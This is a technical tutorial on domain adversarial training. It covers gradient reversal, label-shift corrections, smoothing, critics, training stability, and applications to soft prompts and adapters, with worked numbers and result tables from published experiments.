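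The study also describes a stress test that anyone with domain labels can copy. Tan and colleagues resampled the test data to vary the link between domain and answer from strong in one direction to strong in the other. They measured the link as the logarithm of the ratio between the two domains' shares of positive answers. For pooled training on the first three datasets in the table, worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly as this log ratio moved away from its training value (R² between 0.86 and 0.97). Accuracy on data like the training data did not predict accuracy after the shift. They trained with the link in one direction only and advise testing both.

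### A warning about the wrong method

In their review of earlier work, Tan and colleagues warn that adversarial training can reduce robustness when a spurious correlation (a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no bearing on it) changes at test time. They did not measure this themselves. Their wording closely follows *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022), which is about a different kind of adversarial training that alters inputs.

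The mechanism there applies only to altered inputs. If an attacker can change an input only by a fixed total amount, a model that relies on many features forces the attacker to spread that change across them. Spurious features then become useful to the model even when they predict poorly. Moayeri and colleagues showed this in linear regression and found that image classifiers trained on altered inputs relied more on backgrounds. None of their models had a domain classifier, so the result is no reason to distrust domain classifiers.

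Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) give better evidence for a similar worry in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and trained an adversary to remove information about negation words, which are common in contradictions. They varied how often negation and contradiction went together. They measured reliance on negation by comparing the model's accuracy on examples that broke the pattern with the accuracy of a model trained without the pattern. The adversary reduced the reliance, but much of it remained. On two collections of tweets, where the unwanted attributes were the author's gender and race, the adversary made no significant difference. When they started from a classifier that hardly used negation, adversarial training made the classifier start using it.

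An adversary trained to detect negation can score well by using features of contradiction, because the two occur together. The reversed gradient then weakens features the task needs, and the task loss can push the encoder to compensate with anything else that predicts the answer, including negation. Kumar and colleagues proved a related result for linear models on a fixed representation. An encoder that keeps the unwanted attribute can give the adversary exactly the same accuracy as one that removes it, while separating the task's classes by a wider margin, so training may produce the encoder that keeps the attribute.

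### Balancing the sources and conditioning the adversary

Balanced sampling removes the link between domain and answer from the training data. It needs task labels and domain labels for the sources and nothing from the target, but it discards examples. In the 20/80 design, cutting all four combinations of domain and answer to the size of the smallest leaves 40 per cent of the examples. If the chatbot team has 10,000 English questions and 1,000 Spanish ones, with the frequencies in the invented table, the smallest group is the 400 Spanish questions labelled "refer", and a fully balanced set has 1,600 of the 11,000 questions.

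Upsampling repeats examples from the small groups, so it discards no data, but on average it did slightly worse than downsampling (0.64 against 0.65 on the first three datasets, and 0.56 against 0.62 on the others). Tan and colleagues point out that neither method works well when the domain variable has hundreds of rare values. A continuous variable such as pollution level has no natural groups to balance.

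Another approach, *conditional adversarial training*, keeps all the data but gives the domain classifier the correct answer along with the representation. With the 20/80 link, the classifier can predict the domain correctly 80 per cent of the time from the answer alone. The encoder can't change the answers, so the reversed gradient acts only on the domain information that the representation adds. The aim is to match representations across domains within each class, as in generalised label shift.

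This is a better objective than the plain adversary's. The label-shift lower bound implies that with a fully domain-invariant representation of the 20/80 data, the two domains' error rates would sum to at least 60 percentage points. Tan and colleagues also show that, under certain causal assumptions, a predictor robust to provenance shift must give predictions that are independent of the domain given the correct answer. The conditional adversary trains for this condition directly, but its scores in the table are about the same as pooled training's, so training evidently did not achieve the condition.

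In domain adaptation, the target domain has no labels to give the adversary, so the usual version uses the model's own predictions. This weakens the method because the encoder can change those predictions. It can reduce the adversary's accuracy by making the model predict each answer at the same rate in both domains, which is wrong under label shift. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the lower bound also applies to this version.

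### Estimating the target's label frequencies

A reweighted adversary needs the target's label frequencies, which the team has to estimate without target labels. Suppose again that the classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful source requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If both rates hold in the target, and q is the unknown share of harmful requests there, then

share of target requests flagged = 0.95q + 0.02(1 − q)

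If the classifier flags 48.5 per cent of target requests, then q = 0.5. If 10 per cent of source requests are harmful, each harmful one gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

For any number of classes, the weights are w = C⁻¹μ, where C is a table of how often each combination of predicted and correct answer occurs in the source, and μ lists how often the model predicts each answer in the target. Inverting C is unstable with limited data, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead use least squares to find the non-negative weights that best fit Cw = μ. They update the weights after every pass through the data, averaging the new estimate with the old one.

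The method assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same in the target domain, but distribution shift tends to change them. If the classifier misses 25 per cent of harmful requests in the target rather than 5, it flags only 38.5 per cent of requests there. The formula then gives q = 0.39 and a weight of 3.9. The adversary trains on the wrong mixture, and the resulting model is used to make the next estimate.

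The method worked well on images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues built 100 pairs of handwritten-digit domains with different label frequencies, and the reweighted adversary beat the plain one on all 100, by an average of 6.55 points. The average gain was 8.14 points with the true weights. But they reported each model's best test accuracy at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels.

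Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *RLSbench*. They built 560 source-target pairs from 14 datasets, shifted the target's label frequencies by varying amounts, and used accuracy on held-out source data to choose when to stop training. The adversarial methods often beat training on the source alone when the shift was mild, but often fell below it when the shift was severe. Reweighting the adversary improved on the plain version, but it still often did worse than source-only training under severe shifts.

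Garg and colleagues got better results with two simpler corrections. Before each pass through the data, they used the model to predict the target labels, then sampled the target so that the predicted classes were equally common. They balanced the source by its true labels. After training, they multiplied the model's probability for each class by that class's estimated frequency in the target and rescaled the results to sum to 1. For example, a model trained on balanced data might give a request a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. If 10 per cent of target requests are harmful, the corrected chance is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.54), or about 7 per cent.

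These corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large label shifts and changed it by less than half a point when there was no label shift. Both depend on the model predicting the target labels well, because wrong predictions lead it to balance the target data incorrectly.

On text, the best method overall was source-only training with corrected final probabilities, which uses no adversary. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single collection, CivilComments. But the correction takes minutes to apply to an existing classifier, so it is sensible to try it first.

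### How many domains, and how accurate the labels must be

Domain generalisation needs at least two source domains, but there is no firm rule for how many more to use. Varied sources help, but each extra one brings its own label frequencies. Tachet des Combes and colleagues mention an earlier finding that too many source domains hurt performance, and suggest, without testing it, that label shift may be the reason.

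Very small domains can also make the measured difference between domains unreliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on how far this measurement can be from the true difference across several domains, and the limit depends on the size of the smallest domain. Twenty product categories with 200 reviews each may therefore work less well than five broader ones with 800 each, provided the merged categories have similar label frequencies.

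Merging domains can also hide a link between the kind of input and the label. Suppose 80 per cent of headphone reviews are favourable and 20 per cent of charger reviews are. With equal numbers of each, a single "electronics" domain is 50 per cent favourable, so the label count in the second check shows no imbalance. The model can still learn that reviews mentioning chargers are usually complaints, and an adversary given only the "electronics" domain doesn't directly discourage this. The count is worth repeating on a finer division of any domain that mixes different kinds of input.

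Domain labels can also be wrong, or meaningless because two domains barely differ. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversary then memorises the mislabelled examples and becomes overconfident, which makes training unstable. They propose *environment label smoothing*, which replaces a label of 1 for the recorded domain and 0 for the rest with softer values, such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for three domains. Smoothing raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.7 to 65.9 per cent.

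For two domains they derive how much smoothing suits a given amount of error. Let γ* be the best value for the recorded domain when all labels are correct, and let e be the share of labels that are wrong. The value to use is then

γ = (γ* − e) / (1 − 2e)

With γ* = 0.8 and a tenth of labels wrong, γ is 0.875. Noisier labels need less smoothing because random errors already soften them on average. If e is larger than 1 − γ*, γ would have to be above 1, and smoothing can't make up for the errors. The derivation also assumes that errors are random and equally common in both directions. A language detector that labels short Spanish questions as English breaks that assumption, because its errors depend on the text.

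Zhang and colleagues further report that their smoothed adversary loses little accuracy even when the domain labels are random. Random labels carry no information about the domains, so training with them should come close to ordinary pooled training. The small drop in accuracy is therefore only limited reassurance, since it could mean that the correct labels were not contributing much. Anyone can run the same check by shuffling the domain labels and training again.

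## Training the adversary

Domain adversarial training uses a single objective. Ganin and colleagues write it as the task loss minus λ times the domain loss:

E = L_task − λ L_domain

L_task is the average task loss on labelled source examples, and L_domain is the domain classifier's average loss on examples from every domain. The encoder and the task head train to lower E, and the domain classifier to raise it. With θ for a part's parameters and μ for the learning rate, each step makes three updates:

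- Encoder: θ_e ← θ_e − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_e − λ ∂L_domain/∂θ_e)
- Task head: θ_t ← θ_t − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_t
- Domain classifier: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_domain/∂θ_d

Apart from the minus sign in the first update, this is ordinary training on two tasks at once. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn features that make the domains easier to tell apart. The paper's formula also multiplies the third update by λ, but Ganin and colleagues fixed that factor at 1 in their image experiments so that the domain classifier would learn as fast as the task head.

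A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier produces all three updates in one backward pass. For book and kitchen reviews, a training step looks like this:

```
x_book, y_book = next batch of book reviews with ratings
x_kitchen      = next batch of kitchen reviews, same size

z_book    = encoder(x_book)
z_kitchen = encoder(x_kitchen)
task_loss = cross_entropy(task_head(z_book), y_book)

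z = join(z_book, z_kitchen)
r = reverse(z, λ)      # forward: r = z; backward: gradient × (−λ)
domain      = 0 for each book review, 1 for each kitchen review
domain_loss = cross_entropy(domain_classifier(r), domain)

backpropagate(task_loss + domain_loss)
update encoder, task_head and domain_classifier
```

The code adds the domain loss to the task loss because the reversal layer already supplies the minus sign. One formula in the paper has both a minus sign and a reversal layer, and code that followed it literally would train the encoder to reveal the domain and the domain classifier to misclassify it. A short run with λ = 0 exposes this mistake, because the domain loss rises when it should fall.

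For domain generalisation, the batch holds labelled reviews from every source, and the domain label has one value per source.

### One step in numbers

Suppose the representation is a single number z, and the domain classifier is a logistic classifier with a weight of 1, so it gives a review the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of being about a kitchen product. For a kitchen review with z = 2, p is 0.881 and the domain loss is 0.127.

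The gradient of that loss with respect to z is p − 1, or about −0.119. Without reversal, gradient descent would increase z and make the review easier to recognise. At λ = 0.5, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −0.5, giving about +0.06, so the encoder's update decreases z toward the boundary at 0, where the classifier gives each domain a probability of 0.5.

At z = 6, p is 0.998 and the gradient is only −0.0025, about 48 times smaller. The encoder therefore gets almost no signal to change this feature, even though it identifies the domain almost with certainty. Cross-entropy gives small gradients on examples that the classifier already gets right. This is fine for training the classifier, which has little left to learn from those examples, but their features are the ones the encoder most needs to change. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* makes this criticism of gradient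 reversal in an appendix.

The problem is older than language models. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) notes that the domain classifier converges quickly early in training, which makes the encoder's gradient vanish. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Residual Transform Networks* (2018) says that vanishing gradients make training unstable and make the results depend on the starting weights.

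One remedy is to give the encoder its own loss. An appendix to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the first paper on the deep version, suggests training the encoder on the domain loss with the labels swapped, so that it learns to make kitchen reviews look like book reviews. Another option is a *domain confusion* loss, which is lowest when the classifier gives every domain the same probability. The table shows the gradient at a kitchen review's feature under each loss, before multiplying by λ. Positive values push z down.

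| z | p | Gradient reversal | Swapped labels | Domain confusion | Probability as loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.119 | −0.381 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.498 | 0.002 |

Gradient reversal pushes hardest on reviews that the domain classifier already gets wrong, such as the one it scores at −2, and moves them further from the boundary. Swapped labels push hardest on the features that most reveal the domain, but they keep pushing at a score of 0, where the classifier can't tell the domains apart. Domain confusion is the only one of the three methods that stops pushing at 0.

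*A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) replaced gradient reversal with alternating updates that use swapped labels. The change stabilised training in some early experiments, but the paper recommends trying both methods.

### Training in separate phases

The classifier in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* is a transformer that reads the output of the first two-thirds of the model's layers. In each round, the classifier trains to convergence on a large set of instructions. Its weights then stay fixed while the model trains against it. The appendix reports that this alternating training worked better than a gradient reversal layer but gives no figures.

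Training in phases doesn't by itself strengthen the weak gradient. The paper's loss for the model is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the unwanted class. The slope of that loss is p(1 − p), shown in the table's last column, and at z = 6 it is as small as the reversed gradient. If the phased version does work better, a more likely reason is that the classifier starts each round well trained, so its gradients reflect the information in the representation at that point. Anyone who trains in phases could also swap the labels to strengthen the gradient.

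A weakness of phased training is that the frozen classifier goes out of date as the model changes, so the model can lower its loss by moving the domain information somewhere that this classifier ignores. The domain loss therefore rises while the model trains and falls while the classifier trains. The useful measure is the loss at the end of each classifier phase. If it rises from round to round, the domain is becoming harder to detect, but if it stays level, the model is only evading one classifier after another.

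In 2014, Ajakan and colleagues considered alternating in this way, but found that updating everything at each step was simpler and worked well enough. Their networks had at most 200 hidden units, so this is weak evidence about language models.

### Critics and softened labels

A Wasserstein critic avoids the weak push by replacing the domain classifier's probability with an unbounded score, f(z). Training raises the average score of kitchen reviews and lowers that of book reviews, while a penalty keeps the slope of f close to 1:

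critic loss = mean f(book) − mean f(kitchen) + β × mean (‖∇f(ẑ)‖ − 1)²

Here ẑ is a random point on the line between a book review's representation and a kitchen review's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best critic's score gap estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the book representations would have to move to match the kitchen ones. The encoder trains to reduce this gap. In the one-number example, the critic f(z) = z has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the gradient it passes to the encoder is as large at 6 as at 2.

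This takes more computation, because the penalty needs a gradient of a gradient and the critic usually needs several updates for each encoder update. The score gap also depends on the scale of the representation. If the encoder halves every vector, the gap on the loss curves also halves, although the domains remain just as easy to separate. Normalising the vectors before they reach the critic prevents this.

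Label smoothing keeps the classifier but makes it less confident. If kitchen reviews are labelled 0.9 instead of 1, the classifier's best output is 0.9, so training no longer drives it towards 0.998. If the encoder's loss keeps the hard label, the gradient at p = 0.9 is 0.1, about 40 times the gradient at z = 6. If the encoder's loss also uses the softened label, the gradient is zero at 0.9, and beyond 0.9 it pushes the feature away from the boundary. Softening only the classifier's labels therefore seems safer, though Zhang and colleagues reported gains from smoothing on CivilComments.

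### Where to attach the classifier and how large to make it

With two equally common domains, a classifier that only guesses has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A domain loss near 0.69 may mean that the method is working, that the adversary never learned, or that the features have collapsed, in which case the task loss will also be close to that of guessing. Under label shift, the domain loss should be lower. In the earlier example of harmful requests, a classifier that predicts the domain from harmfulness alone has a loss of about 0.59. Ganin and colleagues add the two domains' average losses, which doubles these figures and the effect of a given λ.

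The result of adversarial training depends heavily on which token positions the adversary is attached to. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital stays while an adversary learned to predict the patient's recorded race from the final layer's vector at the last prompt token. Race is not a domain here, but the training procedure is the same. With five equally common groups, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. At the chosen checkpoint, a new linear classifier had an accuracy of 20.3 per cent on that vector, but about 32 per cent on the average of the vectors at all prompt tokens. When Liu and colleagues attached the adversary to that average instead, accuracy fell only to 30.8 per cent.

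At the last token, the same model fine-tuned without the adversary gave 23.0 per cent. There was little information to remove, so the result there is also less impressive than it looks.

The adversary should read the same representations as the task head. If it reads only the last token at a middle layer, later layers can recover the domain from other positions through attention. This problem doesn't show up in the loss curves, because the domain loss looks normal even though other positions still contain domain information. Attaching the adversary to a very early layer causes a failure that is easier to see. The encoder has few weights below that layer, so it may be unable to remove the domain information, and the domain loss stays low.

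Ganin and colleagues say the domain classifier should be able to represent every function the task head can, since the theory depends on this. They used a logistic classifier for reviews and two hidden layers of 1,024 units for most image tasks, a choice they call arbitrary. If the classifier is too small, its loss stays near 0.69 even when λ is 0, although a larger one could separate the domains. If it is too powerful, its loss falls close to zero and stays there, and the encoder receives gradients like the one at z = 6.

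### The adversary weight, learning rates and adapters

Ganin and colleagues increased λ during their image experiments:

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

Here p is training progress from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by halfway. The low initial weight limits the effect of the still untrained domain classifier on the encoder. Ganin and colleagues didn't tune this schedule, but *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses it to train soft prompts with frozen encoders.

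A final value near 1 may be much too high for a language model. Liu and colleagues trained with six fixed values of λ and measured the quality of the summaries by ROUGE-L, which scores their overlap with human-written ones. After 2,000 steps, the results were:

| λ | ROUGE-L | Race predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.90 | 23.0 |
| 0.02 | 14.34 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 11.65 | 23.4 |
| 0.10 | 10.27 | 23.2 |
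| 0.20 | 8.91 | 23.6 |
| 0.50 | 7.24 | 22.8 |

The largest weight halved the quality of the summaries and removed no more information than the smallest. The only results close to 20 per cent came from earlier checkpoints, including the 20.3 per cent at step 1,200 with λ = 0.02. The margins of error are about ±1.6 points, so part of the later rise could be noise. Still, these results favour small weights and frequent checkpoints. The task loss rises with λ when λ is too high, and the domain loss looks the same as in a run with λ = 0 when λ is too low.

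If the learning rate is too high, the two sides can chase each other. Suppose kitchen reviews have the feature value m and book reviews −m, and the classifier has weight w. Near zero, the updates are approximately:

w ← w + μm/2

m ← m − μλw/2

A positive m increases w, and a positive w decreases m until m falls below zero. The negative m then brings w below zero too. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the point (m, w) circles the origin about once every 126 steps, and each circle is 17 per cent wider than the last. The domain loss swings above and below 0.69 by a growing amount.

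*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient descent with a reversal layer settles near a solution only if the learning rate is below a limit. The limit depends on how strongly the parameters circle relative to the inward pull of other forces, such as the task loss. If weight decay of 0.01 pulls both m and w towards zero, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.08.

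Acuna and colleagues also compared optimisers on handwritten digits. Plain gradient descent was the most stable, adding momentum made it less stable, and Adam was the least stable, diverging at learning rates above 0.001. This is inconvenient for training language models, which usually relies on Adam or a variant of it.

They recommend a two-stage step that computes the gradient, takes a trial step, computes the gradient again and moves by the average of the two gradients. In the example without weight decay, this cuts the growth per circle from 17 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. On a large task that moves from synthetic images to photographs, it raised accuracy from 71.7 to 73.8 per cent and took less than twice as long. They also report gains on Amazon reviews but didn't test a large language model.

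Adam divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so multiplying the domain classifier's whole loss by a constant has almost no effect on its updates. A separate learning rate works better for controlling how fast the classifier learns. λ still matters for the encoder, where it sets the balance between the task gradient and the reversed domain gradient.

Occasional spikes in both losses suggest outliers. Jung and Kim (2020) limited gradients to 0.1 in *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, following earlier speech research which found that a single outlier could send a very large gradient through the reversal layer.

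Low-rank adapters are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. They limit how far the encoder can move, which should make collapse less likely than with full fine-tuning, and removing them restores the original model. They may also leave the encoder too little freedom to hide the domain. If so, the task loss stays low, but the domain loss remains well below the level expected from random guessing, even as λ rises. Liu and colleagues, who trained only adapters, suggest this limited freedom as one reason the averaged vector still revealed race, but they did not compare adapters with full fine-tuning, so the trade-off remains a guess.

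### The original Amazon reviews experiment

The first real test of the method, long before large language models, used the twelve pairs of product types described earlier. Each review was represented as a list of 5,000 counts of words and word pairs, and reviews with four or five stars were labeled positive. For each pair of product types, Ganin and colleagues tried nine values of λ between 0.01 and 1.

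They then repeated the experiment with features from a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct a review after losing half of its features. The autoencoder learned from unlabelled reviews in both domains. The figures are accuracies on the target, in per cent:

| Source → target | Plain network | With adversary | Plain network, denoised features | With adversary, denoised features |
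|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books → DVDs | 79.0 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
| Books → electronics | 74.7 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Books → kitchen | 77.8 | 77.9 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| DVDs → books | 72.0 | 72.3 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| DVDs → electronics | 73.2 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 80.9 |
| DVDs → kitchen | 77.8 | 78.3 | 85.3 | 84.9 |
| Electronics → books | 70.9 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| Electronics → DVDs | 73.3 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
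| Electronics → kitchen | 85.4 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| Kitchen → books | 70.8 | 70.9 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Kitchen → DVDs | 73.9 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Kitchen → electronics | 84.1 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| Average | 76.1 | 76.3 | 80.3 | 81.3 |

The denoised features alone added about 4 points on average, and the adversary added about 1 more. Most of that extra point came from three source-to-target pairs: books to electronics, DVDs to electronics, and electronics to DVDs. On the original features, a linear support vector machine trained without target data beat the adversarial network on three of the twelve pairs.

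The denoised features also made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw word counts did, even though they improved transfer. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory behind their method. The result is consistent with the bound, since better features can lower the source error or the best joint error by more than the divergence rises. But it shows that good transfer doesn't require a low divergence.

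### Choosing settings without target labels

In domain adaptation, the team has no target labels with which to compare values of λ. Ganin and colleagues used *reverse validation*, which checks whether a model's predictions on the target can be used to recover the labels of the source:

1. Set aside 10 per cent of the labelled book reviews.
2. Train an adversarial model on the remaining book reviews and the unlabelled kitchen reviews.
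3. Use this model to predict ratings for the kitchen reviews.
4. Train a second model in the opposite direction, with the kitchen reviews and their predicted ratings as the source and the book reviews, without ratings, as the target.
5. Test the second model on the book reviews set aside in step 1, using their true ratings.

The team repeats this for every combination of settings and keeps the one with the lowest error in step 5. Each combination needs two training runs, so testing nine values of λ takes eighteen runs. Ganin and colleagues skipped the search in their image experiments because of the computation it required.

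Reverse validation can also give a perfect score to a model that fails completely on the target domain. In the interval example from Zhao and colleagues, the encoder lines up each source class with the opposite target class, so the first model gets every target label wrong. If the second model lines up the domains in the same way, it reverses those labels again and classifies the source perfectly, so the validation error is zero. Ganin and colleagues got better accuracy when they started the second model from the first one's weights, but this probably makes the second model more likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

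Ajakan and colleagues chose the settings for the 2014 version of the reviews experiment using 100 labelled target reviews. The adversarial network averaged 76.6 per cent accuracy and the plain one 76.3. At that accuracy, the standard error on 100 reviews is about 4 points, far more than the difference between the two averages. The researchers also searched 81 combinations of settings for the adversarial network and only nine for the plain one, which had no λ to set.

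Other experiments use far more target labels than this. Acuna and colleagues chose their settings for the digit experiments by measuring accuracy on the target, which they describe as usual practice. A team with no target labels shouldn't expect to match figures obtained this way.

Reverse validation needs unlabelled target data, so it can't be used when the target domain is unseen. The closest substitute is to hold out each source domain in turn, train on the others and choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains. With books, DVDs and electronics as sources, this takes three runs for each value of λ, each trained on only two domains.

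## Applying it to soft prompts and distilled reasoning

Domain adversarial training has less control over a model's features with a soft prompt than with low-rank adapters. Standard prompt tuning trains only the prompt's vectors, and the frozen model still computes the features that mark a review as about a kitchen product. The prompt can only influence how much of that information reaches the position where the task head and the domain classifier take their input, and the same few vectors must also adapt the model to its task.

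### What a few vectors can change

In a transformer, information moves between positions through attention heads. For each position, a head computes a weighted average over the positions it can read, with weights that sum to 1. If the soft prompt receives a share a of that weight, then

head output = (1 − a) × average over the text + a × average over the prompt

In the first layer, the average over the text is what the head would output with no prompt. Suppose this average is 1 for a book review and −1 for a kitchen review, the average over the prompt is 0.4 for both, and a is 0.7. The head then outputs 0.58 and −0.02. The prompt has reduced the gap from 2 to 0.6, but a domain classifier with larger weights can separate the reviews as easily as before. Any difference between praise and complaint in the same head shrinks by the same factor.

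To hide the product type and keep the sentiment, the prompt has to draw attention to itself in the heads that mostly carry product type and not in the others. The prompt has more influence in later layers, where the text vectors have already mixed with it, but that influence is still indirect.

During training, the gradient of the task loss and the reversed gradient of the domain loss both update the soft prompt's vectors. If a change to the prompt improves the task but also makes the domain easier to detect, the two gradients partly cancel. When all of a model's weights are trained, it can resolve some of these conflicts by using different weights for the two goals, but a soft prompt has few parameters to divide between them.

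### Whether the two losses compete

Guo and Yu report in their survey that the task loss and the domain loss compete when prompt tuning is applied to T5, a pretrained encoder–decoder model, and they attribute this to the low capacity of soft prompts. They cite their own study with Li, *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation* (Guo, Li and Yu, 2022), which measured poor results with an adversary but offered low capacity only as a hypothesis.

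Guo and colleagues froze T5-large and trained a prompt of 100 vectors, which has about 102,000 parameters compared with the model's 770 million. The domain classifier was a single linear layer. Training used all the labelled source data and all the target training inputs without their labels, so this was domain adaptation. The tasks were to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing (the MRPC and QQP datasets) and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI, SNLI, SICK and CB). The table gives percentage accuracy on the target, with the standard deviation over three training runs. The last two columns show methods that alter the inputs.

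| Source → target | Plain soft prompt | With adversary | Altered inputs | Altered inputs guided by a domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC → QQP | 60.9 ± 4.6 | 63.9 ± 1.8 | 64.8 ± 4.6 | 68.9 ± 0.8 |
| QQP → MRPC | 65.7 ± 3.4 | 63.6 ± 4.8 | 68.9 ± 1.5 | 71.2 ± 0.4 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 79.2 ± 1.0 | 72.4 ± 5.9 | 81.0 ± 1.0 | 82.1 ± 0.1 |
| MNLI → SICK | 51.8 ± 0.7 | 61.9 ± 2.7 | 51.4 ± 1.4 | 55.2 ± 1.0 |
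| MNLI → CB | 63.2 ± 5.7 | 59.8 ± 4.4 | 67.8 ± 5.8 | 68.3 ± 2.6 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 75.6 ± 0.4 | 70.3 ± 3.6 | 77.1 ± 1.3 | 79.1 ± 0.1 |
| SNLI → SICK | 52.7 ± 1.9 | 51.5 ± 1.2 | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 53.8 ± 0.5 |
| SNLI → CB | 47.6 ± 3.7 | 42.3 ± 2.2 | 45.8 ± 0.8 | 49.4 ± 4.2 |
| Average | 62.1 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 66.0 |

The adversary lowered accuracy in six of the eight pairings. One of its two gains, on QQP, is doubtful because F1, which balances missed paraphrases against false alarms, fell from 63.6 to 57.6. The other, a ten-point gain on SICK, almost vanished when Guo and colleagues trained the prompts further on eight labelled SICK examples per class. The adversarial prompt then scored 73.4 and the plain one 72.9.

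The adversary also lowered accuracy on SNLI, the source domain, from 88.9 to 85.3 per cent and raised the standard deviation from 0.1 to 3.2. Competition between the losses would produce this pattern. But the study doesn't show that the prompt's size was the cause, because it included no adversarial runs with a longer prompt or trainable model weights. The weight on the domain loss, λ, may also have been too high. The training formula weights the domain and task losses equally, whereas Liu and colleagues found that a weight of 0.05 was enough to damage the output in the hospital summaries experiment. The survey also cites instability in adversarially trained BERT models, where capacity was less limited.

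The results on CB point to a different problem. With a handwritten prompt and no training at all, the frozen T5 scored 55.4 per cent on CB, better than either soft prompt trained on SNLI. Guo and colleagues compared the words used in each class and found that SNLI's "neutral" examples resemble CB's "yes" examples more than CB's "neutral" ones. An adversary that aligns the two datasets as wholes could easily match the wrong classes, as in Zhao and colleagues' interval example. (CB's test set has only 56 examples, so each is worth almost two points.)

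Guo and colleagues' own method, OPTIMA, uses the domain loss only to help find alterations to the source inputs. For each input, it searches for a small alteration that changes the model's prediction as much as possible and also makes the domain classifier mistake the input for a target one. It then trains the prompt to perform the task and to keep the model's prediction the same with and without the alteration, without passing the domain loss's gradient to the prompt.

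The table's last two columns compare altering inputs without and with the domain classifier. The average was 63.6 per cent without it and 66.0 per cent with it. Domain information was therefore useful in these experiments, even though reversing the classifier's gradient into the prompt usually hurt performance.

### Separate prompts for separate domains

AdSPT (Wu and Shi, 2022) is an early method that combines soft prompts with a domain adversary. It adds a few trainable vectors and a masked position to each review, and RoBERTa fills that position with "good" or "bad". Wu and Shi gave each domain its own vectors because the likeliest word at the masked position depends on the product. In their examples, that word was "useful" for a book review and "real" for a video review.

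They tested it on the Amazon reviews, with 2,000 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. These are average accuracies over the twelve source–target pairs, in per cent:

| Method | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.25 | 88.56 |
| Fixed prompt in words ("It is" and a blank) | 91.12 | 92.06 |
| Soft prompts | 92.45 | 93.14 |

With soft prompts, the adversary added 0.7 points on average and helped in eleven of the twelve pairs. Switching from ordinary fine-tuning to soft prompts added 4.2 points. An earlier model with extra pretraining on sentiment averaged 92.68 and beat AdSPT by 1.5 to 3.1 points on all three pairs with kitchen reviews as the target.

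AdSPT shows little about the capacity problem, because it trained all of RoBERTa's weights along with the soft prompts. In Wu and Shi's objective, λ multiplies the task loss, so anyone who reuses their settings with a larger λ will weaken the adversary.

Separate prompts let training shift each domain independently. The same kind of freedom produced the harmful encoder in the interval example, which moved source inputs one way and target inputs the other. Separate prompts also leave the method without a prompt for a domain absent from training.

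A successor, *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2025), does freeze the model. Its method, ATOP, grades school essays on a topic for which it has no graded examples. Each topic is a domain. The input to a frozen BERT model includes eight vectors shared by all topics and eight specific to the essay's topic. Training alternates between the two sets, and the reversed gradient reaches only the shared vectors. ATOP trains the target topic's vectors on provisional grades inferred from the most similar essays. It also trains small scoring networks on top of BERT.

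The dataset has 12,987 essays on eight topics. Each run used seven topics as sources and the ungraded essays of the eighth as the target. Scores measure agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. ATOP averaged 0.594. Removing only the adversary lowered the average to 0.575, and removing only the topic-specific vectors lowered it to 0.584.

This result counts against capacity as a general explanation. ATOP's shared prompt has 8 × 768 = 6,144 numbers, about a seventeenth as many as the T5 prompt, yet the adversary improved the average. Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts of 2 to 32 vectors and found that length made little difference. The tasks, models and trainable parts differ too much for a direct comparison with T5, and the result tables don't include the spread between runs. Still, a team whose adversarial prompt performs badly should probably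 lower λ before making the prompt longer.

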